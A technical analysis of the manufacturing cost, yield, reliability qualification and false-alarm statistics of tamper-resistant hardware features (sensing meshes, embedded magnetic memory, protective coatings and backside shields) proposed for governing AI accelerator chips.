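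A broken mesh wire is harder to work around, because the detector can't distinguish a manufacturing fault from a cut, and a bypass setting would be as risky here as on a lock circuit. If every mesh fault is fatal, the immature layer still removes a third of the dies that would otherwise be sold, leaving 53 sellable dies out of 100 instead of 79. The loss is 26 dies, compared with 15 in the simple model, because more dies were sellable to begin with.

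Dividing the mesh into zones would save some chips with mesh defects. At the factory, the manufacturer could permanently mark a zone as faulty and switch off the computing unit beneath it. It must be impossible to add such a mark later, and an attacker must not be able to reach anything important nearby through the unprotected patch. This approach would not work for a faulty zone over the guarantee processor unless the chip had a spare one under an intact mesh.

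Analogue shields tolerate slightly more manufacturing variation, because the factory can record each wire's normal reading, so a wire that came out a little thin need not count as broken. If that wire later deteriorates, though, it may set off a false alarm in service.

### What a layer costs in money and time

Foundries keep mask and wafer prices private, so estimates of the cost of a single layer are indirect. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis put TSMC's original 3-nanometre process at about 25 extreme-ultraviolet layers, almost double the number in N5. It estimated, partly from rumours, that N3E wafers cost about 35% more than N5 wafers. If a dozen extra layers accounted for the whole increase, each would add about 3% to the wafer price. This is only a rough guide, because N3E dropped some of those layers, which would make the true figure higher, while other changes also raised the price,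 which would make it lower.

A mesh would probably cost less than that, because its wires could be coarse enough for older, cheaper tools. If all 80 layers in the earlier example cost the same, one more would add 1.25%. So 1–3% of the wafer price seems a reasonable range for one mask layer.

Yield loss also adds to the cost. Losing 3.9% of good dies raises the cost of each remaining one by 4.1%, so a mature layer would raise the cost of a good die by 5–7% in total. An immature layer would raise it by 51–54%. If dies were a tenth of the cost of a data centre, which is probably too high, these increases would add at most 0.7% and about 5% to the data centre's cost. The increase from a mature layer is therefore below the lowest of Petrie and Aarne's thresholds for a significant burden, while the increase from an immature layer is roughly at their threshold for features that regulation requires.

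The price of the mask matters only for small production runs. Even at an assumed price of $500,000, the mask would add $5 to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000 accelerators. The cost per chip would be significant for a designer making a few thousand chips, who would also have to pay for another mask if the mesh needed correcting.

A common industry rule of thumb is that each mask layer adds one to two days to production. Eighty layers would then take roughly three to five months, which is consistent with the time a leading-edge wafer spends in the factory. A mesh with its via layer would add two to four days to every wafer. That is a small delay for the customer, though the extra steps also take up machine time.

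While the layer is immature, lost output could be a bigger problem than the added cost. In July 2026 TSMC was already converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips to meet strong demand, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). An accelerator maker that lost a third of its good dies might not be able to buy more wafers to replace them.

### From an immature layer to a mature one

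Yield learning closes the gap between the two cases. Engineers run a batch of wafers, inspect them between steps and test the finished structures electrically. They match the failures to the inspection images, cut through a few bad spots and look at them under an electron microscope. The cause may be, say, a flaking chamber wall or a polishing step that leaves thin patches in the metal. They fix it and run the next batch.

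If each round halved the mesh layer's defect density, four rounds would bring an immature layer from 0.05 to about 0.003 defects per square centimetre. On the 8-square-centimetre die, the yield loss would fall from 33% to 18%, 9.5%, 4.9% and 2.5%. In practice, the reductions vary from round to round because engineers usually find the most common causes first.

Later rounds also need more wafers. A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, so a mesh covering all of it would have around 35 fatal defects at a density of 0.05 per square centimetre but only three or four at 0.005. At the lower density, a batch of 25 wafers would have fewer than 90 defects to study, which is enough to measure the density to within about 10% but perhaps not to find a rare cause.

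The mesh's wires are easy to test one by one, and the mesh is added near the end of manufacturing, so engineers can hold back partly finished wafers and try several versions of the last steps on them. If each round of trials took six weeks, four rounds would take about half a year. If every round needed new wafers from the start, the four rounds would take a year or more. Neither estimate includes qualification.

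TSMC's disclosures show how far this kind of learning can go for a whole process:

| Process | What TSMC disclosed | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | 0.09 defects per cm² | Three quarters after volume production began |
| N5 | 0.10–0.11 defects per cm² | Early in volume production, August 2020 |
| N3E | Roughly level with N5 at the same age | In volume production, May 2024 |
| N2 | Below N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage | Two quarters before mass production, April 2025 |

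Cutress gives the defect densities for N7 and N5, Shilov gives the comparison for N3E, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* gives the one for N2. By the Poisson formula, an 8-square-centimetre die would yield 49% at N7's density and 41–45% at N5's. The first N5 products were phone processors, and a 1-square-centimetre die would have yielded about 90% at N5's density.

The N2 evidence is weaker because Tom's Hardware had no absolute values and printed a chart that an AI tool had redrawn from TSMC's data. The article places N2 below all three older processes, but also describes its curve as starting above N5's and closely matching N3's. N2 has since entered production. In April, Nenni (2026), in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, reported an improved learning curve for N2 and said that TSMC's experience across several generations had kept improving defect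 density even on dies larger than 500 square millimetres, but gave no numbers.

TSMC's latest published yield figure for A14, the process after N2, seems to be from July 2026. Chief executive C.C. Wei said on the earnings call that a product-like test vehicle had reached nearly 90% of the target device performance, and that 256-megabit test memories were yielding nearly 90%. The memory yield had been just over 80% in April, according to IT之家's *台积电：A14制程过去三个月进展迅速* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Tom's Hardware article. In 2023, about two and a half years before N2 production began, Cadence, a design-software company, reported that N2's yield was a little over 50%. In October Wei confirmed that A14 would enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*.

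A process that yields 90% on a small test memory would yield far less on an accelerator, which is much larger. Shilov lists the area of one memory cell on N3E as 0.021 square micrometres. At that size, 256 megabits of cells take up 5.6 square millimetres, or perhaps 7 with the circuits around them. A 90% yield on arrays that small implies about 1.5 defects per square centimetre, and at that density almost no 8-square-centimetre die would work. This probably overstates the problem for logic, because memory cells pack their features more tightly. But A14's yield still has to improve a lot before the process can produce very large dies economically.

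Wei also said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". That timeline is for a complete process with new transistors. Adding one coarse wiring layer made with familiar metals is a far smaller job, and it can begin on a node that already yields well.

The mesh's defect density would fall faster if more wafers carried it. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC says defect density falls mainly because of production volume and product variety, since more wafers and more kinds of layout expose faults sooner. If only one customer wanted the mesh, it would lack that variety, but the volume might still be enough. At about 28 good dies per wafer, 100,000 accelerators would need about 3,600 wafers, and even at the mature density those wafers would contain more than 12,000 mesh defects for engineers to learn from.

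## Embedded magnetic memory: qualifying extra masks and a new material

A tamper-sensing mesh needs one or two extra masks and uses metals the factory already has. Embedded magnetic memory needs two to five extra masks, plus magnetic films that ordinary logic processes don't use. Four foundries have developed it, mostly for carmakers and makers of small controllers. Their development dates show how long it takes to qualify a new process module, a group of manufacturing steps that make one kind of structure.

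### Why a governance feature might want it

A chip can write an antifuse only once, but some governance features need to change what they store. A lock might keep the owner's remaining usage allowance through a power cut instead of resetting it to zero. A firmware check needs a version counter that only goes up, so that the owner can't reinstall an old release with a known flaw. Someone has to replace a key if it leaks, and a tamper response may need to erase keys.

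Designers can get the same functions from ordinary SRAM with a battery, or from a separate memory chip. But the battery has to last as long as the accelerator, and an attacker can tap or swap a separate chip. Small controllers have traditionally used flash memory on the die. Flash stores charge in special transistors that require high voltages. It stops scaling at around the 16- and 22-nanometre nodes, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Expands 22FFL With Production-Ready RRAM and MRAM on FinFET*. Accelerators use much newer processes.

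### How the cell works

The storage element is a magnetic tunnel junction, a pillar with two magnetic layers separated by an insulating film thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. The reference layer keeps a fixed magnetic direction, while the free layer stores the bit and can flip. The pillar's electrical resistance is low when the two directions match and high when they are opposite, so the chip reads the bit by passing a small current through the pillar. It writes with a larger current, whose direction determines which way the free layer points. In Intel's version, the pillar is 60 to 80 nanometres wide, the insulator is magnesium oxide, and the free layer is based on an alloy of cobalt, iron and boron.

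Each pillar sits in the wiring above an ordinary transistor, between the first and fifth metal layers in TSMC's 22-nanometre version and between the second and fourth in Intel's. This position keeps the number of extra masks low. SemiWiki's *32Mb Embedded STT-MRAM in ULL 22nm CMOS Achieves 10ns Read Speed*, which summarises results TSMC presented in 2020, reports that magnetic memory needs two to five extra masks, while flash, which changes the silicon itself, needs 12 or more. If each extra mask adds 1–3% to the wafer price, as estimated for the mesh, magnetic memory would add 2–15% and flash at least 12–36%.

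The array takes up little room. SemiAnalysis reports a density of 16 megabits per square millimetre for TSMC's latest 16-nanometre version, so a one-megabit block would cover about 0.06 square millimetres. As with a small mesh, few defects in the new layers would land on it, though residue from the added steps can damage wiring elsewhere.

A cell keeps its bit because flipping the free layer takes energy. In a simple model, a cell at absolute temperature T holds its bit for an average time of

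τ = τ₀ × exp(E / kT)

where E is the energy needed for a flip, k is Boltzmann's constant and τ₀ is about a nanosecond. TSMC's 22-nanometre memory keeps data for ten years at 150 °C with about one bit in a million failing. In this model, that requires E to be about 2 electronvolts, or 54 times kT. A larger E would hold the data longer, but the chip would need more current to write, and that current gradually damages the insulator.

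Wear limits how often a counter can advance. TSMC's 16-nanometre memory withstands a million writes per cell. A simple counter that advanced every minute would wear out its lowest bit in just under two years, while one that advanced every hour would last more than a century.

Writing takes more current in the cold, so an owner who wants to cheat might be able to stop a counter from advancing by chilling the chip. TSMC's memory adjusts the write voltage to the temperature and checks the result, and a governance feature should not continue until that check succeeds. An owner could also scramble the data with a magnet. In TSMC's tests, 100 hours in a field of 3,500 oersted, the strength found in a commercial wireless charger, corrupted essentially all the data. A shield 0.3 millimetres thick on the package reduced the errors to about one bit in a million, but an owner could remove it, so the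 chip should lock if its stored data is unreadable. Keys also stay in the cells when the power is off, which gives an attacker with laboratory tools plenty of time to look for them, whereas battery-backed SRAM loses its contents when someone disconnects the battery.

Soldering is another problem, because it heats the package to around 260 °C. TSMC specified in 2020 that its 22-nanometre memory would keep data through 90 seconds at that temperature. But Dillinger (2022), summarizing a later TSMC presentation in *Technology Design Co-Optimization for STT-MRAM*, writes that there is no point in loading data before assembly. The memory needs some factory settings to work, and TSMC stores them by using some magnetic pillars as antifuses. A designer could keep a chip's permanent identity in such cells and load the rewritable keys and counters after soldering.

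### TSMC's dates

TSMC began offering 22-nanometre magnetic memory in 2018, according to MRAM-Info, a trade news site. The later milestones come from the same site, TSMC's *2022 Annual Report*, *2024 Annual Report* and 2025 report, and TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026).

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2018 | TSMC offers 22 nm magnetic memory |
| 2020 | It announces a 16 nm version, with risk production planned for late 2021 (to replace flash) and late 2022 (to replace working memory) |
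| 2022 | The 16 nm version completes reliability qualification; TSMC expects automotive qualification in 2023 |
| 2024 | TSMC develops a smaller 16 nm cell, expects automotive qualification in 2025, and starts work on 12 nm and 5 nm versions |
| 2025 | A "second generation" 16 nm memory passes automotive qualification |
| 2026 | TechInsights notes 16 nm automotive chips from TSMC and the chipmaker NXP |

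TSMC expected its memory to pass automotive qualification in 2023, but the version that passed in 2025 used a different cell. SemiAnalysis gives the new cell's area as 0.0249 square micrometres, 25% smaller than the earlier 0.033, and TSMC also added the ability to read and write at the same time. It is unclear whether the original cell ever passed. TSMC may have missed its date, or it may have decided that carmakers would prefer to wait for the smaller cell.

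TSMC took about two years, from 2020 to 2022, to get from the announcement to reliability qualification, and it already had a 22-nanometre version to work from. Its engineers published results from a 16-nanometre test memory in 2020, so development must have started earlier. Two years is therefore a lower bound for moving a known module to another node, and designing one from scratch would take longer.

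A second lag, between a node's first logic chips and its embedded magnetic memory, matters more for accelerators. TSMC had been making 16-nanometre logic chips since 2015, about seven years before the memory arrived at that node. This is partly because the main buyers of embedded memory are carmakers and controller companies that don't need the newest transistors. TSMC now lists data centres among the intended markets for its 5-nanometre magnetic memory, but that version was still in development at the end of 2025.

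TSMC also offers resistive memory, which is cheaper. It has a similar layout but stores the bit in an oxide film, where a voltage moves oxygen atoms to make or break a conducting path. Customers started volume production with the 22- and 28-nanometre versions in 2022. The 12-nanometre version completed technical qualification for consumer products in 2024 and qualified for production in 2025, while automotive qualification was still under way. A 6-nanometre version entered development in 2024. Resistive memory usually wears out sooner than magnetic memory. Intel's resistive cells lasted about 10,000 writes, compared with a million for its magnetic cells, and TSMC's 22-nanometre resistive version qualified for 100,000 in 2025. That is plenty for a key that changes once a month, but too few for a usage counter that updates often.

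### Samsung, GlobalFoundries and Intel

Samsung has moved magnetic memory to the smallest node so far. It began mass-producing a 28-nanometre version in 2019, and in October 2023 it planned to add 14 nanometres by 2024, 8 by 2026 and 5 by 2027. In May 2024 a Samsung vice president said that the 14-nanometre version was complete and the 8-nanometre version almost complete, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next-Generation Memory Combining Advantages of DRAM and NAND*. Nearly two years later, in April 2026, Mertens (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process* that yields for the 8-nanometre version were good enough for mass production. Samsung had hoped for a 30% gain in density over its 14-nanometre memory but got 11.5%, though write speed improved by 62.5%.

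Some problems came back at the smaller size. *Advancing Automotive Memory* (Nenni, 2026) describes an 8-nanometre memory, presumably Samsung's. When engineers etched the closely spaced pillars, material landed back on them and caused short circuits. The newer process also applied more heat while the upper wiring was built, which reduced the difference between high and low resistance and made bits harder to read. The engineers had to change the free layer's composition to withstand the heat, then adjust the reference side of the stack to balance easy writing against long retention. A foundry that moves a security module from one node to the next should expect similar rework.

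Products are only starting to appear. In May 2026 the design company SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech, a Chinese AI-chip company, taped out an accelerator with this memory, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve 8nm eMRAM Edge AI SoC Tape-Out* (2026). The chip is for robots, cars and personal computers and handles models of up to 2 billion parameters, so it is far smaller than a data-centre accelerator. Samsung developed the underlying 8-nanometre logic process in 2017 and was still preparing an improved version for similar products in October 2026, according to 이 (2026) in *삼성 파운드리, DUV 쓰는 8나노 공정 '8LPU' 2세대 내놓는다*. The memory therefore followed the logic process by about eight years.

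The production date for Samsung's 5-nanometre magnetic memory is uncertain. Mertens' headline puts production at the end of 2027, but the article puts it at the end of 2026. The later date fits Samsung's 2023 plan better. In June, Wang (2026) reported only that Samsung had secured key technology for the memory cell, in *Samsung reportedly moves closer to 5nm-class MRAM as TSMC advances its roadmap*.

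GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that doesn't make leading-edge logic, qualified 22-nanometre magnetic memory early. Shilov (2020), in *GlobalFoundries' 22FDX with MRAM is Ready*, reports that by February 2020 the memory had passed the automotive grade for temperatures up to 105 °C, and that the company planned to reach the 125 °C grade the following year. Its test chips survived five rounds of soldering.

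Intel called both magnetic and resistive memory production-ready on its 22FFL process in 2019. The supporting figure was a bit yield above 99.9%, which could still leave almost one cell in a thousand bad. At that rate, a 256-bit key would have about a 23% chance of including at least one bad cell, so the memory would need spare cells and error correction. Intel is missing from TechInsights' 2026 list of companies with commercial products in these memories, but the list gives only examples, so its absence is weak evidence that Intel never sold any.

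All four companies had working magnetic memory at 22 or 28 nanometres by about 2020. None has announced a qualified version at 5 nanometres or below, the processes used for the leading accelerators. For now, a designer who wants this memory would have to put it on a separate security chip made on an older process.

### What qualification involves

JEDEC, the chip industry's main standards body, divides the qualification of a foundry process into two levels. At the first level, engineers look for wear-out in special test structures, such as long wires, rows of vias and isolated transistors. At the second, they test a technology qualification vehicle, a working chip that resembles a real product. JEDEC's *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2024) covers these second-level tests. The first-level guidelines set no pass criteria, so the foundry must take them from other standards or agree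 on them with customers.

The test structures have to cover at least five kinds of wear:

- Electromigration: current gradually moves metal atoms along a wire until it breaks or touches its neighbour.
- Stress migration: mechanical stress opens gaps in the metal even when no current flows.
- Dielectric breakdown: an insulator under voltage develops a conducting path.
- Hot carrier injection: fast electrons damage a transistor's insulator.
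- Bias temperature instability: voltage and heat gradually shift the point at which a transistor switches on.

The finished product then goes through its own tests. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), or JESD47, sets out the best-known list. JEDEC has revised it several times, most recently in August 2025, but the figures here come from the 2009 edition. The central test runs 77 parts from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more and the highest rated voltage, and allows no failures. Other parts go through storage at 150 °C, hundreds of hot-cold cycles, damp heat, and electrostatic shocks.

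Rewritable memory needs additional tests. Engineers write to the cells repeatedly for up to 500 hours, then bake some of the parts to see whether worn cells still hold their data. They keep others at room temperature and read them continually, because reading can also disturb a stored bit.

JEDEC warns against using the list mechanically for devices that might fail in new ways, as magnetic memory does. According to SemiWiki's summary of a 2022 talk by Jun He, TSMC's head of quality and reliability, the company had to develop its own procedures. Strong write currents degrade the insulator in the pillar, so TSMC works with customers to build current limiters into their designs. It also has to specify the strongest outside magnetic field the memory can tolerate. Some customers include a sensor that measures the local field and corrects the write if necessary. He also said that the standard tests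 at constant maximum voltage had been stricter than customers' product results justified, so TSMC was adding tests with changing voltages. A foundry would similarly have to work out how a tamper sensor fails before it could choose a useful test.

Laboratory testing is fairly quick. The 1,000-hour test takes six weeks, and the longest memory sequence takes about two months. Qualification becomes slow when a test fails, because engineers have to find the cause, change the process, wait three to five months for new wafers and repeat the test. Each failure adds roughly half a year, so two would delay even a module with a sound basic design by about a year.

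### When an existing process changes

A supplier must also requalify a product after certain changes. JEDEC's list of these changes includes a new type of circuit element, an added memory block, a new metal or insulator, a change to the vias and a different die coating. Almost any physical governance feature would involve at least one of them. Minor changes to the logic may need only a check that the chip still works, which is one more advantage of features built from standard circuits.

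Suppliers have to tell customers about such changes in advance. The current rules are in JEDEC's *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025). Companies apply them in similar ways. Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)* commits the company to notifying customers of major changes that affect a product's form, fit or function or could harm its quality or reliability, and to explaining the reason and expected effects. NXP's *change management and customer communication* sets 90 days' notice and counts no reply within 30 days as acceptance. Altera's *Quality Policies* sets the same 90-day minimum, with shorter advisories for trivial changes such as a new label.

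These rules are for chip companies and their buyers, but they show why a foundry would avoid adding a security layer to every wafer on a process. Every customer would have to review the change, and some would run their own tests. Making the layer an option in the design kit would leave other customers' wafers unchanged. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also want the change notices, because even a small later change in metal thickness could shift the normal reading of a mesh.

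### How much 231 parts can show

Three lots of 77 make 231 parts. Suppose that 1% of all parts would fail the test. The chance that 231 parts chosen at random would all survive is 0.99²³¹, or just under 10%. If all of them do survive, engineers can say with 90% confidence that no more than about 1% of the whole population would fail. In general, for a failing share p and n parts without a failure, the limit comes from

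(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.10

which is close to p = 2.3 / n when p is small. JEDEC also lets a supplier pool data from similar products. With 700 parts, for example, up to three may fail and the 1% limit still holds.

A 1% limit on the failing share would be poor for a finished accelerator. Companies expect the real share to be far lower, but proving that directly takes many more parts. JEDEC's table for early failures requires 9,163 parts without a failure to show a rate of 100 per million, and only at 60% confidence. At 90%, it would take about 23,000. Even 231 accelerators would cost about $7 million at an assumed $30,000 each. JEDEC permits a third of the usual sample for a unique and costly part, but testing 77 parts without a failure limits the failing share only to about 3%.

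Memory engineers can avoid this problem because one chip holds a huge number of cells. TSMC's 16-nanometre test chip has 168 megabits. If every cell on one chip passed, the error rate would be below about 0.014 per million with 90% confidence, at least for that chip. This is how TSMC can plausibly give a chip failure rate below one per million after a million writes without testing millions of chips. But cells on the same chip share a wafer and its processing, so engineers still need to test several lots.

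A tamper alarm may appear only once on each chip. The foundry could get good statistics on manufacturing faults by building a test chip with thousands of copies of the alarm circuit and its sensor. The test chip would be much less useful for studying false alarms caused by the package, the cooler or the power supply, because all the copies would be under the same conditions.

### How heat stands in for time

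Nobody can wait five years to find out whether a part lasts five years. Engineers heat the parts instead, because many kinds of wear speed up with temperature. The usual formula for the speed-up between service and test is

AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/T_service − 1/T_test)]

Temperatures are absolute, and Ea, the activation energy, measures how strongly heat accelerates a particular kind of failure. JEDEC's example uses an Ea of 0.7 electronvolts, a test temperature of 125 °C and a service temperature of 55 °C. The acceleration factor is 78.6, so 1,000 hours of testing represent about nine years of service.

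An accelerator may run much hotter than 55 °C. If the chip stays at 85 °C, the same formula gives a factor of only 9.8, and 1,000 hours of testing represent little more than one year. The test would have to last about six months to represent five years of service.

The answer also depends heavily on the activation energy (Ea). At 85 °C, the 1,000-hour test represents about seven months of service if Ea is 0.5 electronvolts and about three years if it is 1.0. For the loss of stored charge from flash, JEDEC uses 1.1 electronvolts, which makes a 100-hour bake at 125 °C equivalent to about five months at 85 °C. With the 2 electronvolts estimated earlier for a magnetic cell, the same bake would represent seven years, although the true figure would differ because E falls as the temperature rises in real cells. Foundries therefore measure the activation energy by testing at several temperatures,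 which takes more parts and more time.

### False alarms in a large cluster

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each with a tamper alarm that disables the chip, and the operator will accept one false alarm a year. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, and 231 parts pass the 1,000-hour test at 125 °C without one, the highest rate consistent with the result at 90% confidence is 2.3 divided by the total years of service the test represents. The table uses an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts.

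| Chip temperature in service | Service time each tested part stands for | Possible false alarms a year in 10,000 chips | Parts needed to show one a year or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 9 years | 11 | 2,600 |
| 70 °C | 3 years | 33 | 7,700 |
| 85 °C | 1.1 years | 89 | 21,000 |
| 105 °C | 4 months | 300 | 69,000 |
| Any, if heat does not speed up the fault | 6 weeks | 870 | 200,000 |

At 85 °C, an alarm design could pass the standard test and still disable an accelerator every four days. That rate is an upper limit, not a forecast, but it shows that the cluster's operator would learn little from the test. O'Gara and colleagues' concern about false alarms in large training runs is therefore hard to settle with ordinary qualification.

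The bottom row of the table may be the most relevant. Heat speeds up corrosion and the wear of insulators, but it does little to reproduce the effects of a technician bumping a rack, a dip in the supply voltage or a firmware update that changes a sensor's timing. For such causes, testing 231 parts for six weeks provides only 26 years of combined operating time. Running parts hot for a short time before sale, known as burn-in in the international standard (IEC 2025), would remove some weak parts but would not help with these causes either.

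A trial in working data centres would be more informative. The manufacturer could ship accelerators with the alarm set to record events instead of disabling the chip. If 23,000 of them ran for a year without a false alarm, the operator would have 90% confidence that a cluster of 10,000 would see no more than one a year. A trial of that size is realistic, since large clusters already contain more than 23,000 accelerators. The chips would lack their tamper response during the trial, so the trial would have to start at least a year before an agreement depended on the alarm. The switch from recording to disabling would also have to be irreversible, or an owner could set the alarm back to recording.

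The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. If an alarm catches 231 out of 231 trial attacks, it probably catches at least 99% of attacks like those. But a real attacker would look for a method the testers had not tried, and testing a random sample of attacks doesn't measure how well the alarm would catch a new one. Making the alarm more sensitive might catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms.

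False alarms would do less damage if the chip's response were reversible. If a false alarm burns out the chip or scrambles its antifuses, the owner loses an accelerator. At 89 false alarms a year, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would lose almost 1% of them annually, worth about $2.7 million at the price assumed above. If the alarm only erases a key from rewritable memory, an inspector can examine the enclosure and load a new key, and the accelerator is back in use after perhaps a day. Rewritable memory may be worth its extra masks for this reason alone. The drawback is that anyone who can steal or imitate the inspector's authority to load keys could also revive a chip after a real attack.

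## Protective coatings and backside shields: bringing in a special material

Foundries accepted magnetic films because carmakers and controller companies wanted to buy the memory made with them. Coatings that detect intruders have had fewer buyers. Researchers at Philips built one for the front of a chip, and the French research institute CEA-Leti built a shield for the back, but neither seems to have reached production.

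### The Philips coating

Smartcard makers have long tried coatings that are hard to remove, sometimes with a sensor that checks whether the coating is still there, but an attacker with a focused ion beam can rewire the sensor's yes-or-no signal. Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues (2006), in *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*, avoided this problem by making the coating itself a physically unclonable function, so that damaging it destroys the chip's key.

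The coating is made of aluminophosphate, a very hard and chemically resistant material, filled with particles of titanium nitride and titanium dioxide. The particles block light, and their random sizes, shapes and positions make the coating's capacitance vary from place to place. The Philips team sprayed the coating on top of the chip. Comb-shaped aluminium sensors 0.12 millimetres square sat beneath it in the top metal layer, and a circuit on the same chip read them. The sensors therefore needed only ordinary wiring, and the coating was the only new material.

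The team measured 36 chips with 31 sensors each, using one sensor per chip as a reference. The thickness of the sprayed coating varied, so they subtracted each chip's average reading. The remaining differences between chips were about 19 times as large as the measurement noise. Three bits from each of the other 30 sensors gave a 90-bit fingerprint. Fingerprints from different chips differed in about half their bits, while repeated readings of one chip differed in fewer than four bits. Correcting those errors uses up some of the secret, so a 128-bit key would need 174 bits, or 58 sensors.

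The attack tests were small. On one chip, the team used an ion beam to dig two holes, each 0.1 millimetres square and 1.5 micrometres deep, into the 6-micrometre coating. This changed 14 of the 90 bits, too many for the error correction to fix, so a chip using this scheme would have shut down. A hole 15 micrometres wide and 4 micrometres deep also clearly changed the reading of the sensor beneath it. None of these holes went through the coating, and narrower ones might disturb the sensors less.

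An attacker who probed the damaged chip could still learn part of the key. Tuyls and colleagues estimate that about 2⁵¹ candidates would remain for a 128-bit key, though their formula and error rates seem to give a number closer to 2⁵⁹. An owner of AI accelerators is unusually well equipped to try them all. If each accelerator tested a million candidates a second, 10,000 of them would need under three days for 2⁵¹ and just under two years for 2⁵⁹. Doubling the number of sensors would roughly square the number of candidates, so this weakness looks easy to fix.

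A large die is harder to protect. Error correction tolerates a certain share of wrong bits. If sensors spread over an accelerator gave a fingerprint ten times as long, the chip would have to tolerate about 40 wrong bits, and a hole that changed 14 would no longer destroy the key. The designer would need to divide the coating into zones, each able to stop the chip by itself. Covering 8 square centimetres edge to edge would also take about 55,000 sensors of this size, which would occupy metal that the accelerator needs for power. Because accelerator dies sit face down, thousands of solder connections would have to pass through the coating.

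### The identity circuit that did reach the market

Philips spun out its work on physically unclonable functions in 2008 as Intrinsic ID, which built its business on ordinary memory rather than the coating. In the company slides *Hardware Intrinsic Security, from theory to practice*, van der Leest lists the coating's disadvantages as high production cost and a limited set of responses. Memory-based identity also has a limited set of responses, but it uses only standard components.

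According to van der Leest, 1.03 kilobytes of SRAM is enough for a 128-bit key that fails less than once in a billion attempts, even if 21% of the bits are noisy. With memory cells the size of those on TSMC's N3E process, that much SRAM would cover about 180 square micrometres. The 58 coating sensors would cover nearly 5,000 times that area, not counting the supporting circuits in either case.

Synopsys bought Intrinsic ID in March 2024, according to *Synopsys Adds AI-Driven Tools, Acquires PUF Security Firm* (Dahad, 2024). Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons (2026) report in *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* that Intrinsic ID's memory-based technology is now in more than 1.5 billion devices. They say it needs no tuning or requalification for each node, because every new process includes SRAM from its first release. Schrijen also co-wrote the 2006 coating paper.

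SRAM, though, replaces only half of what the coating did. It gives a chip an identity, but someone could drill through the wiring above the memory without changing its power-up pattern. The commercial record shows that chipmakers preferred the cheaper way to get a key, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would pay to detect drilling.

### CEA-Leti's shield for the back

Protection on the front of a chip does not stop attacks through the silicon from the back. *Si Substrate Backside* (Nagata and Miki, 2024) describes the back as an emerging attack surface for chips mounted face down. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a laser aimed at the back can disturb the transistors.

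Borel, Deschaseaux and colleagues (2017), in *Backside Shield against Physical Attacks for Secure ICs*, presented the Leti shield at a packaging conference. CEA's *Shielding chip backsides from physical attacks* (2017) describes its parts:

- A metal serpentine runs between two polymers, one of them opaque to infrared. Metal plugs through the silicon connect it to the front, where the chip can check that it is intact.
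- Deep cavities at random positions weaken the silicon, so that the die breaks if someone tries to grind or mill it.
- A textured metal screen blocks lasers.

*A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips* describes a shield built on whole wafers after they were thinned to less than 200 micrometres on a glass carrier. According to the paper, the work needs only standard packaging techniques. The paper also proposes using such a shield to make a secure package out of unsecured chips.

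CEA attacked prototypes with chemicals, ion beams and infrared lasers, and concluded that the shield "appears to be effective". The announcement doesn't give the number of prototypes or a success rate, so the result is hard to assess. The next step was to improve fabrication and balance cost against protection. There is no public sign that a chipmaker has since adopted the shield. CEA-Leti has continued to work on protective packaging, and CEA's *Integrated circuits get two-in-one protection against hardware attacks* (2021) describes a layer of ferrite particles that weakens electromagnetic signals entering or leaving a chip.

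The Leti shield in its present form would be a poor fit for an accelerator. The plugs take up room among the transistors, and the newest processes already use the back of the chip for power wiring. A die designed to break under attack might also crack when a technician clamps a heavy cooler onto it.

### Heat through the back

Heat may rule out the polymers altogether. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

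ΔT = q × d / k

where q is the heat flow per unit area, d is the thickness and k is the thermal conductivity. If a B200's 1,200 watts spread evenly over 16 square centimetres of silicon, q is 75 watts per square centimetre. The table uses rough conductivities for each kind of material.

| Layer | Thickness | Assumed conductivity (W/m·K) | Added chip temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain polymer | 20 µm | 0.2 | 75 °C |
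| Polymer with heat-conducting filler | 20 µm | 2 | 7.5 °C |
| Philips-type coating | 6 µm | 1 | 4.5 °C |
| Silicon | 20 µm | 150 | 0.1 °C |

The temperature rise would be larger in busy parts of the die, which give off more heat than average. A thin ceramic coating looks tolerable, but 20 micrometres of plain polymer does not. The designer could avoid the problem by putting the cooler inside the protected space. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the coolant pipes through the enclosure wall, or keeping a closed coolant loop inside and passing the heat to a second loop at the wall.

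### Why a chip factory resists new materials

Copper is a useful precedent because foundries did accept it, at some expense. It makes better wires than aluminium, but it moves quickly through silicon and can ruin transistors. Semiconductor Digest's *Contamination concerns dull copper`s benefits* reports that researchers at Sematech, an American industry consortium, found no measurable problem from copper in the air and worried more about contact. A wafer with copper on its back contaminates the chuck that holds it in a measuring tool, and the next wafer picks up the metal. R&D World explains that copper can also sink into a wafer and come out later, so a wafer with a clean surface may still contaminate a tool. Dornisch, Li and Brongo, engineers at the chipmaker Conexant, considered the danger especially critical for wafers still at the transistor stage.

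Factories handled copper by keeping it separate, with its own gowns, maintenance tools and wafer boxes. That made sense because copper improved chips for a great many customers, whereas a governance coating might have only one. The Philips recipe would also concern a process engineer because phosphorus and aluminium both change how silicon conducts, and because it involves spraying hard particles, which chip factories are designed to keep out. Nanothermite, the reactive layer that Petrie and Aarne list for destroying a chip, is the extreme case, since the factory would have to bring in a material designed to ignite.

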